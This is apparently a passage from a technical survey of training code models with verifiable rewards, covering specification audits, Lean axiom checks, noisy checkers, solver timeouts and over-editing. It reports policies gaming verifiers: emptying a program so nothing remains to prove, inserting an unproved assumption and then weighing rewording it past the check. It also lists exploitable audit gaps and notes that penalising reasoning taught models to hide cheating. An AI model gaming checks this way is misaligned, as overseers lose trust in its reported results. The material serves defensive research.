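With the reward for verifying, the smallest model had as high a verification rate as the largest, but its specifications matched the reference only about half as often. At 14 billion parameters, this reward raised the verification rate by 30 points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Adding the strength reward lowered the verification rate by 7 points and raised the share of strong specifications by 18, which seems worthwhile.

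DafnyComp, a harder test that Yan and colleagues built, uses programs that chain together several functions from LeetCode problems, and the specification has to describe what the whole chain does. On 300 of these programs, the 14B model's answers passed the verifier 14.0% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3% after imitation training alone and 2.7% for Claude. Its specifications were at least as strong as the reference for 23 programs (7.7%), up from 14 (4.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is with imitation training, so it doesn't show how much the strength reward contributed.

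One published example shows that the strength of a specification can be hard to judge. A program searches a square grid for a cell marked "p". The reference specification requires that such a cell exists and guarantees that the returned position contains it. The trained model's version drops the requirement. It guarantees that the grid has no "p" if both returned coordinates are −1, and that the position contains one if neither is −1.

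Yan and colleagues call this version strictly stronger. As printed, though, neither clause covers a result such as (−1, 5), which the reference forbids. They insert the comparison into the program before checking it, so Dafny may have used the code to rule out that result. But Dafny ignores this code when it verifies a method that calls it, so the result would not be ruled out there.

### An audit that overrides the verifier

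Ma and colleagues give the policy a specification and require the policy to return it unchanged. They run an *integrity audit* on every submission, and a failed audit overrides a pass from the verifier.

The *specification check* extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original clause by clause, ignoring formatting, comments and the order of independent clauses. It rejects the program if the policy has weakened, strengthened, added or removed a clause, or narrowed a type in a method's signature. The comparison includes termination clauses, since a method that never returns can satisfy any postcondition. The policy can still add assertions inside a method's body, because Dafny has to prove them.

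The *proof check* scans for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. These include assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs, and directives that exclude part of a program from verification. The scan ignores comments and text strings and allows any construct that was already in the task.

The score combines the audit with the obligation ratio Ω from the previous section, which measures how much of the required proof the submission completes:

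$$s = \Omega - 1.0\,A - 3.0\,U + 2.0\,V$$

A is 1 if the submission fails the audit, U is 1 if it fails the proof check in particular, and V is 1 if it verifies and passes the audit. Otherwise each is 0. The outcomes rank as follows.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Changes the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
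| Assumes a claim instead of proving it | −2 or lower |

In runs without the penalty for not submitting, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty training steps. Not submitting must still score higher than using an unproved assumption, or a policy that couldn't find a proof would do better by assuming the result.

A changed specification scores at least −1, so Ma and colleagues aren't quite right to describe −1.5 as above the score of any dishonest attempt. If one episode in a group of four changes the specification and scores −0.6 while the other three submit nothing, GRPO gives the altered program an advantage of +1.73 and reinforces it. This is probably a minor problem as long as the group contains an honest attempt, because even an honest program that doesn't compile scores 0.

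When one attempt uses an assumption, the large penalty strongly discourages it, but also makes the update distinguish much less between a poor proof and a nearly complete one among the other attempts. In the previous section's example of four failed attempts, the three that compiled had advantages of −0.15, +0.05 and +1.46. If the fourth had used an assumption and scored −3 instead of failing to compile, those advantages would be +0.46, +0.50 and +0.76.

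In one of two logged episodes, the policy had to add annotations to a program that picks the even numbers from an array. Its third submission was almost empty, and the verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next turn, the policy restored the program, added the missing invariant and passed both the verifier and the audit.

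The other task was impossible. One method had to return a whole number whose square lay strictly between x and y, for any x and y more than 2 apart. No such number exists for 4 and 8. The policy found this and inserted an assumption, after which the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. Both penalties applied, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. In its next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

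Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. After training, the 35B model's failure rate fell to nearly zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation. Many of the early failures were probably careless rewriting rather than attempts to cheat, since the untrained models often altered text they had been told to leave alone. The pass-or-fail reward in the main comparison also required a sound proof, so the experiments don't show how often a policy would learn to cheat if the reward came from the verifier alone.

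### What the audit cannot catch

The audit's specification check is more reliable than its proof check because it compares each submission with the original specification, so it doesn't need to anticipate how the policy might change that specification. The proof check looks for constructs on a forbidden list, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the list being complete. If the list omits a way of skipping a proof, the policy can use it to earn the full bonus, and training will reinforce the trick.

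A policy could also exploit the exemption for constructs already in the task. SWE-Proof tasks contain an average of 0.5 axioms each, written by the benchmark's developers. If one of those axioms were false, a policy could use it to prove false statements without adding any forbidden construct.

The audit also assumes that the original specification is right. It would accept the empty `Sort`, and it can't tell the policy that a task is impossible. In the example of the missing square, an honest policy can earn partial credit at best, and the reward gives it no way to report the contradiction. (Defects in the verifier itself are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

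Ma and colleagues audit the program rather than the policy's reasoning because, in earlier research, penalising reasoning that revealed cheating taught models to hide it. Auditing only the program does not reward the policy for disguising its reasoning, though the policy may still learn to disguise the code that exploits the verifier.

### Safeguards in Lean

Lean allows a stricter proof check, because `#print axioms`, the command from the first section, lists every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses at most three standard axioms, so a trainer can reject any proof that depends on any other axiom.

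```lean
theorem absolute_small (x : Int) : absolute x ≤ 100 := by
  sorry

#print axioms absolute_small
```

This theorem is false, and its list of axioms includes `sorryAx`, which marks a missing proof. An axiom that the policy declared would appear under its own name. `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, also adds an axiom to the list, because its result depends on trusting the compiler. Checking against a list of permitted axioms therefore catches shortcuts that a scan for forbidden constructs misses because nobody thought to forbid them.

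The list of axioms doesn't show whether the policy proved the right theorem. A policy could leave the text `0 ≤ absolute x` unchanged and redefine `absolute` to make the theorem easy to prove. The trainer therefore has to compare the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, with the originals. This is the Lean counterpart of the specification check.

Lean files can also run programs while Lean is processing them. Tactics are ordinary examples, but a hostile program could record a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel, or print a false list of axioms. The remedy is to have a separate process, which runs none of the policy's code, read the compiled file and pass every definition and proof through the kernel. lean4checker does this with Lean's own kernel. Other programmers have written separate kernels, which also give some protection against a bug in Lean's.

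### A verified program and a broken repository

Even a perfect audit can establish only that the program meets its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the company Runtime Verification, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the software people actually run, or whether the specification describes what they want.

In SWE-Proof, the verifier (Nagini, for Python) checks only the policy's model of a bug fix, not the repository's code. Ma and colleagues ran an experiment in which the policy also had to fix the bug in the repository, and they graded that fix with the project's own tests, which the policy never saw.

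The reward was the sum of a score for the verified program and a score for the repository fix. The fix's score was the share of target tests it made pass, minus the share of previously passing tests it broke, plus 3 if it resolved the issue completely. To prevent cheating on the repository fix, the trainer blocked network access, discarded edits to test files and ran the tests on a fresh copy of the project.

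Ma and colleagues trained the 35B model once with the proof specialist (the model that rewrites annotations) and once without it. They evaluated each run eight times on 109 held-out issues. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a trend at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real trend.

| | Before training | Best | p-value of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved, with specialist | 59.6% | 72.5% | 0.0008 |
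| Programs verified, with specialist | 76.1% | 88.1% | 0.006 |
| Issues resolved, without specialist | 62.4% | 68.8% | 0.67 |
| Programs verified, without specialist | 84.4% | 89.9% | 0.15 |

With the specialist, the verification and resolve rates both clearly rose. Without it, Ma and colleagues say that verification still improved while the resolve rate did not, but neither trend is statistically significant. The resolve rate had fallen back to 63.3% by the last evaluation.

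The results don't show that proving the required behaviour helps a model fix the repository, because the model was rewarded directly for the fix and there was no run trained on fixes alone. It is also unclear why the specialist, which writes only proof annotations, would improve the fixes. The specialist may have left the policy more turns to work on the repository. But there was only one run of each kind, and the runs started from different checkpoints, so the difference could have other causes.

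The same figures do show that a model can be verified even when the fix doesn't work. Before training, the policy without the specialist verified 92 of the 109 programs but resolved only 68 of the issues. At least 24 issues therefore had a verified program but a fix that failed the project's tests. In the last evaluation with the specialist, there were still at least 16 such issues.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer to connect the model and the software with an automatic translator that follows fixed rules for each construct in the language. Correcting an error in a rule fixes every later translation. An easier check is to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can't prove that they agree, but it can expose some differences.

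### Can models write good specifications?

Writing specifications by hand is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs. Large-scale training therefore creates a strong incentive to let models write the specifications.

Models that translate mathematics into Lean can make a false statement provable by mistranslating it. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark for these models. The model was given the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) Its translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and this impossible assumption made the false statement provable. Every specially trained translator tested on the benchmark made errors of this sort, and the ones that translated correct statements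 best made them most often.

Compiling is a poor test of whether a translation preserves the original's meaning. In another cited study, 89.5% of a system's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

Specifications for code have similar problems. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Verus-SpecGym, an environment for testing model-written specifications of Rust programs, found specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so using a second model as a reviewer would help but wouldn't be enough.

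Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study of specifications that language models wrote for VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java, as evidence that weakened specifications occur in practice. An earlier study, which Yan and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-4o's specifications preserved the program's behaviour but VeriFast couldn't verify them. A reward for verification alone would push a model away from specifications that fail to verify and towards weakened ones.

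A trainer can test a specification on example inputs and outputs before using it in a reward. The `Sort` specification accepts the empty list as an output for [2, 1], so this test would show that it is too weak. The trainer should also check that the specification accepts [1, 2] and that at least one input satisfies the preconditions. The last check would have caught the impossible assumption about 3ˣ. But these checks cover only the chosen examples, a limitation of testing that verification was meant to avoid.

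A flawed specification can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK's code into Lean and sometimes TLA+, another specification language. This produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of concurrent operations). Writing a specification forces the model to state what the code assumes, and some of those assumptions turn out to be false.

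Yan and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, with six common Python bugs translated into Dafny. The trained model wrote meaningful specifications for all six. In three cases, Dafny rejected the faulty program because it couldn't prove the specified behaviour. In the other three, the specification verified. Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how often this would work in practice.

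Bad specifications do less harm in bug finding than in training. A developer can check a suspected bug against the real code, so a false alarm wastes only some time. In training, nobody checks each program by hand, so if a specification accepts wrong programs, training can reinforce them every time the task comes up.

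## What happens when the checker is wrong, slow or undecided?

A checker can give the wrong verdict even when the specification is right and the policy takes no shortcut. Tests can miss a bug, a solver can run out of time on a true claim, and a type checker may lack information about a library. The effect on training depends mainly on whether the policy can learn a pattern in these errors.

### Random errors

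Suppose a checker accepts a wrong program with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the program looks like. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this model. Let r* be the reward from a perfect checker, 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. A right program passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected reward is

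$$E[r \mid r^*] = (1-b)\,r^* + a\,(1-r^*) = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

If a checker passes 5% of wrong programs (a = 0.05) and fails 20% of right ones (b = 0.20), a right program earns 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.05. The gap is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a and leaves the true signal at three quarters of its strength. The signal reverses direction only if a + b exceeds 1, because wrong programs then pass more often than right ones.

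GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct programs then exceeds that of incorrect ones by (1 − a − b)/σ. If half the programs are correct, the gap is 1.52 in this example, compared with 2 for a perfect checker. The paper's theory predicts that whenever a + b is below 1, a policy reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. In the paper's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python using randomly corrupted verdicts, and its accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

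False rejections slow learning most in its last stage. According to the theory, the share of wrong programs after t steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false rejections (b = 0), but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any. With false rejections, halving that share late in training therefore takes twice as many steps in total, rather than about 1.4 times as many.

Random errors matter more on hard tasks. If 10 of 1,000 programs are right, about 8 of those pass, along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. The average update still favours right programs, because they are 16 times as likely to pass, but most of the reinforced programs are wrong. If the policy never solves the task, every pass is an error. At least one program still passes in 34% of groups of eight, and a lone pass gets a large advantage. DAPO's filter keeps these groups because they contain both passes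 and failures. Random errors tend to cancel out because they push the policy in varying directions, but they make training noisier.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested randomly flipped unit-test verdicts. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that flipping whole groups at rates up to 15% kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run. Flipping 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because flipping every verdict in a unanimous group leaves it unanimous, whereas flipping one creates a false contrast.

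Other results fit the theory less well. Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 without errors. When a + b was 0.7, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

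*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the evidence that training tolerates noise. It argues that some supposedly noisy training sets still contained correct answers, and that random noise is a poor model of the errors deterministic checkers make. The second objection applies directly to compilers and type checkers, which normally make the same mistake each time they check the same code.

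### Errors that the policy can repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. They chose arithmetic because a perfect checker exists, and then added specific errors to it. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

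| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

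The policies could recover from false rejections by changing their answers. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. A type checker that rejects a sound way of writing something would similarly lead a policy to write it differently. The code may be clumsier, but the policy can still learn the task. But if the checker rejects every correct program for a task, the policy has nothing to learn from.

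The two trigger words had different effects because "Certainly" appeared before mostly correct arithmetic, while "Python" led the model to write code-like text and an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training.

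The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training worked. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results, probably because the policy learned to answer consistently too high or too low.

Some systematic false acceptances do less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe training on the original MBPP tests, which accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger set of tests rejects. These errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points. Gaps in tests vary from task to task, so the policy may have had no single pattern to learn.

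### Correcting the reward

If a and b are known, the trainer can reverse their average effect. The *backward correction* that Cai and colleagues propose replaces the observed reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the example above, a pass becomes 1.27 and a fail becomes −0.07. A correct program then earns 1 on average and an incorrect one earns 0, as with a perfect checker. But the correction requires knowing both error rates, and when a + b is close to 1, it divides by a small number, which greatly amplifies the noise.

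The *forward correction* needs only b. It weights the update by b for a pass and b − 1 for a fail, which gives 0.2 and −0.8 here. Correct programs get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.75, so training works mostly by making wrong programs less likely.

To estimate b, the trainer sends a random 10% of rejected answers to a small language model for a second check. Suppose the main checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it reviews. That suggests the main checker wrongly rejected about 100 of 500 correct answers, so b is about 0.20. The estimate assumes that every answer the main checker accepted is correct and that the language model judges the rejected answers correctly.

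Cai and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of formatting. The table shows average first-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
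| Rules with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The judge produced worse policies than the rules in every case. In a sample of 500 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 168, while the rules wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52. Appeals alone also did worse than the rules for three of the four models, perhaps because they let some wrong answers through.

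The forward correction improved on the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but it's unclear why. Both corrections only rescale the reward and add a constant, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation, so their comparison with ordinary GRPO can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of removing the normalisation. With the forward correction, for instance, a group in which every answer fails still produces an update. Egashira and colleagues consider the method effectively a change in the learning rate.

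The corrections also helped when the false-rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although a + b was below 1 for both groups of formats. The two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. These experiments didn't include code. Neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong.

Another remedy is to use an accurate but resource-intensive checker some of the time. When checker errors had made learning plateau, Egashira and colleagues largely restored it by using the perfect checker once every ten steps. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step.

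### Proofs that fail for no good reason

An SMT solver given a proof obligation may prove it, find a counterexample, return "unknown" or run out of time. The last two outcomes leave the claim undecided. A verifier can't accept the program without a proof, so leaving a true claim undecided causes a false rejection.

Solvers search with heuristics, and irrelevant changes can alter the path the search takes. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) describes a small Boogie program that passes or fails depending on the order of two unrelated declarations. Boogie is a language that many verifiers use as an intermediate step.

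Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured this effect by shuffling the assertions in solver queries, which doesn't change their meaning. They tested about 60,000 variants on Z3 and cvc5 with a 20-minute time limit. They counted a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if enough of its variants timed out while others finished.

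Among randomly chosen queries, 0% to 9% were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Among queries that had already timed out on at least one solver, 1% to 29% were unstable. For some queries, one order took almost no time and another took nearly 16 minutes. The queries came from other kinds of program analysis and a solver competition, so the rates may differ for Dafny. However, Evans and colleagues note that the mostly small percentages agree with Mariposa, a 2023 conference paper on instability in program verification.

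Twenty minutes per query is usually too long for a training run, and a shorter limit turns more of this variation into timeouts. A new solver version can change the heuristics, so the trainer should keep the version fixed and re-check the reference solutions before upgrading. Normalising each query, for example by standardising names and order, removes some irrelevant differences. Computing a perfect standard form is too slow in general, so *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) uses an approximate method, which it reports works well in most cases.

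Type checkers have more predictable problems. If a library has no type information, mypy normally reports an error at the import even if the program is correct, which teaches the policy to avoid the library. Developers can silence that error, but mypy then accepts almost any use of the library's values and so misses mistakes. Installing the missing type information in the training environment avoids both problems.

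Configuration can matter as much as the choice of tool. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of answers equivalent to the reference. Code checkers also need fixed configurations, because otherwise two machines could score the same program differently.

### Bugs in the checker itself

A verifier is *unsound* if it accepts a false claim as proved. Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a tool on many generated inputs. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compared six mature analysers on tens of thousands of programs and found soundness or precision problems in four. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies trust to approve designs and 50 bugs of various kinds in Frama-C, an analysis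 platform for C. Researchers have also fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* leaves open how dangerous such bugs are. In ordinary use, a programmer would hit one only by accident. Training makes that more likely because the policy submits a huge number of programs, and GRPO then reinforces any wrong program that passes. The risk is probably highest on tasks the policy can't solve, where the only programs rewarded are those that trigger the bug. A second, separately written verifier offers some protection, as Lean's alternative kernels do.

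### The cost of checking

Even a modest training run needs many verdicts. The arithmetic experiments used 256 answers in each of 500 steps, or 128,000 checks. If each check were a ten-second verification, they would take about 356 processor-hours in total, and about 43,000 if each used the full 20-minute limit. Agents that consult a verifier while they work need more checks. The setup of Ma and colleagues allows up to 160 verifier calls for one task, over eight episodes of 20 turns each. Tests can take less time. In the diffusion-model experiments described earlier, leaving them out saved about a tenth of the time per sample.

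The trainer can save time by running fast checks first, so that a program that doesn't parse never reaches the solver. *Caching* stores each verdict and reuses it if the same program reappears with the same specification, tool version and settings. It also prevents identical programs from getting different scores. But it makes a chance error permanent, so undecided results shouldn't stay in the cache indefinitely.

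A time limit in seconds caps how long a check can run, but it makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is. Dafny can instead limit the amount of work the solver does, which makes results easier to reproduce.

Running a second checker takes more compute but can reduce either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Suppose two checkers each have a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, and their errors are independent.

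| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Signal strength, 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Both must accept | 0.25% | 36% | 0.64 |
| Either may accept | 9.75% | 4% | 0.86 |

If errors are random, the signal is strongest when acceptance by either checker is enough. If the policy can learn to trigger false acceptances, requiring both checkers to accept is safer, though the signal is weaker. It is also optimistic to assume that the checkers' errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Two verifiers that use the same solver may also share many errors.

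Undecided proofs are easier to handle because the trainer can run the solver again with a different random seed or order and accept a proof from either attempt. Unless the solver is unsound, this rejects fewer correct programs without accepting any wrong ones.

### How should a timeout count?

If the checker still hasn't decided the claim after a retry, the trainer has to choose a score. For example, a group might contain one program that passes, two that the checker rejects and one that times out, which still needs a score.

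| Treatment of the timeout | Advantage of the pass | Advantage of each rejection | Advantage of the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: pass 1, rejection and timeout 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| No reward: pass 1, rejection −1, timeout 0 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Dropped: pass 1, rejection 0, timeout left out | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |

Giving a timeout no reward sounds neutral, but if rejections cost points, GRPO reinforces the timeout. If the other three programs all fail, its advantage rises to +1.73. The policy can then learn to write programs that exhaust the solver. (If rejections also score 0, this treatment is the same as counting the timeout as a failure.)

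Counting timeouts as failures teaches the policy to write programs that the checker can verify quickly. Developers usually want such programs, but the penalty can also steer the policy away from a good algorithm that is difficult to prove correct. If the other three programs in the group pass, a program that times out gets an advantage of −1.73, even if it is correct.

Dropping the program that timed out avoids this, since the remaining programs all pass and the group produces no update. But it lets wrong programs escape a penalty by timing out. As training makes rejected programs less likely, programs that time out could become more common.

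Similar choices arise when a policy reaches the length limit before finishing its answer. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising unfinished answers adds noise to the reward, and leaving them out of the update helps with short limits but not with long ones. Those results may not apply to solver timeouts, which can depend on the machine as well as the program.

A reasonable default is to retry a check that times out and count it as a failure if it times out again, but to drop results lost to an overloaded or broken machine. Crashes need the same treatment as timeouts, because the program being checked may have caused them. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists grammatically correct inputs that a fuzzer used to trigger errors in the program verifier VerCors. If the trainer dropped every crash, a policy could avoid penalties by writing programs like these. The trainer should also log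 the timeout rate separately from the failure rate, since a rise in timeouts could mean the policy is attempting harder proofs or that it has learned to make the solver run out of time.

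## Why do models write code that nothing requires?

Suppose a model writes this function for an online shop:

```python
def item_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT price FROM item WHERE id = ?", (item_id,)
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The table's real name is `items`, so every query fails and every price comes back as 0. A test that places an order and checks for a receipt still passes. Without the handler the test would crash, and the programmer would find the wrong name at once.

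Once the name is corrected, the database always answers during the tests, so the handler never runs. The tests would pass without it, which makes it unnecessary relative to those tests. It can still do damage after the shop opens, because it returns a price of zero whenever the connection drops, and the rest of the program treats that zero as a real price.

### Measuring an edit against the smallest one

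To measure how much of a change is unnecessary, we need to know the smallest change that would work. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and inserted one or two small faults into each reference solution, such as `<=` in place of `<`. They kept a faulty program only if it failed its tests. The smallest known repair is then to undo the faults. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

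Their main measure is the *excess edit distance*. Let C be the faulty program, G the reference repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two programs is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the reference repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that fixes that token and adds 50 others has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, so the excess is 0.33.

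The second measure, *added cognitive complexity*, is the complexity of the model's repair minus that of the reference repair. Branches and nesting raise the score, so this measure can detect a short edit that makes the code harder to follow.

Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority agreed, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added complexity matched their judgements less often (72.7% and 69.2%). A large excess can also come from a legitimate alternative fix. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with a high excess, one reviewer found such a fix in 17 and unnecessary edits in 79, and couldn't decide about the other four.

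One function needed a one-line fix for an off-by-one boundary error. GPT-5.4 replaced five lines with 60 that validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task can't be the main reason for the extra code.

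The next table shows five of the models, without extended reasoning. The "preserve" columns come from a second run that added one clause to the request, telling the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model | Tests passed | Excess | Tests passed, preserve | Excess, preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
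| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

On average across 50 settings (each a model with or without extended reasoning), the clause lowered the excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. If all of the excess were insertions into a 100-token function, this would be a drop from about 25 unneeded tokens to 15. The share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, with increases in 40 of the 50 settings. Stricter wording can lower the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut it from 0.123 to 0.024 with almost no change in the pass rate.

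More reasoning had no consistent effect. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess stayed at 0.299 and its added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's added complexity fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Across the full list of models, the models that edit the most also tend to pass fewer tests. GPT-5.5 is an exception, and it illustrates a point Zhu and colleagues emphasise, that a model can pass many tests and still edit too much.

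### What the extra code does

To classify the extra code, Zhu and colleagues gathered the passing repairs of five leading models on 2,000 faulty programs and selected the 530 with an excess of at least 0.5, about 6% of the total. GPT-5.5 labelled them, and a repair could have several labels.

| Category | What the model did | Share of all 530 | Share without GPT-5.5's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
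| Defensive generalisation | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Solved the task afresh instead of patching it | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Contract drift | Changed the outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 29.7% |
| Feature accretion | Added plots or reports | 23.6% | 30.0% |
| Dependency fallback | Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself, and without them defensive generalisation drops to second place. Five models independently labelled a sample and agreed well on every category except contract drift, on which they agreed only moderately.

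Contract drift is the most worrying of these, since the extra code changes what the program does. One faulty program was supposed to write measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the faults but also made it write a single array instead. The tests passed, but any program that reads the file line by line would break.

Guards seem to be less dominant in ordinary bug fixes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, compared agents' successful patches for real Python repositories with human-written ones. For every model, more than 15% of the patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human one, and the figure tends to be higher for newer models. Two language models then classified the reasons for the extra length. They attributed it to wordy implementation in around 60% of cases, changes beyond the task in 50–65%,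 and overly defensive code in only 20–30%.

Much of the gap between 64.2% and 20–30% probably arises because the two groups counted different patches. Wang and colleagues included every patch longer than the human one, while the 530 repairs are extreme cases. When Zhu and colleagues extended the labelling to all passing repairs, they found defensive generalisation in 13.8% of those with an excess of up to 0.1 and 34.4% of those between 0.1 and 0.3.

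### Code that swells as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs repeatedly, which shows several rounds of additions where a single repair shows only one. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and the program it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later checkpoints add support for structural patterns and five more languages.

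*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. A function's mass is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths.

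Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs and erosion in 77%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

| | Agents | 473 human-maintained repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
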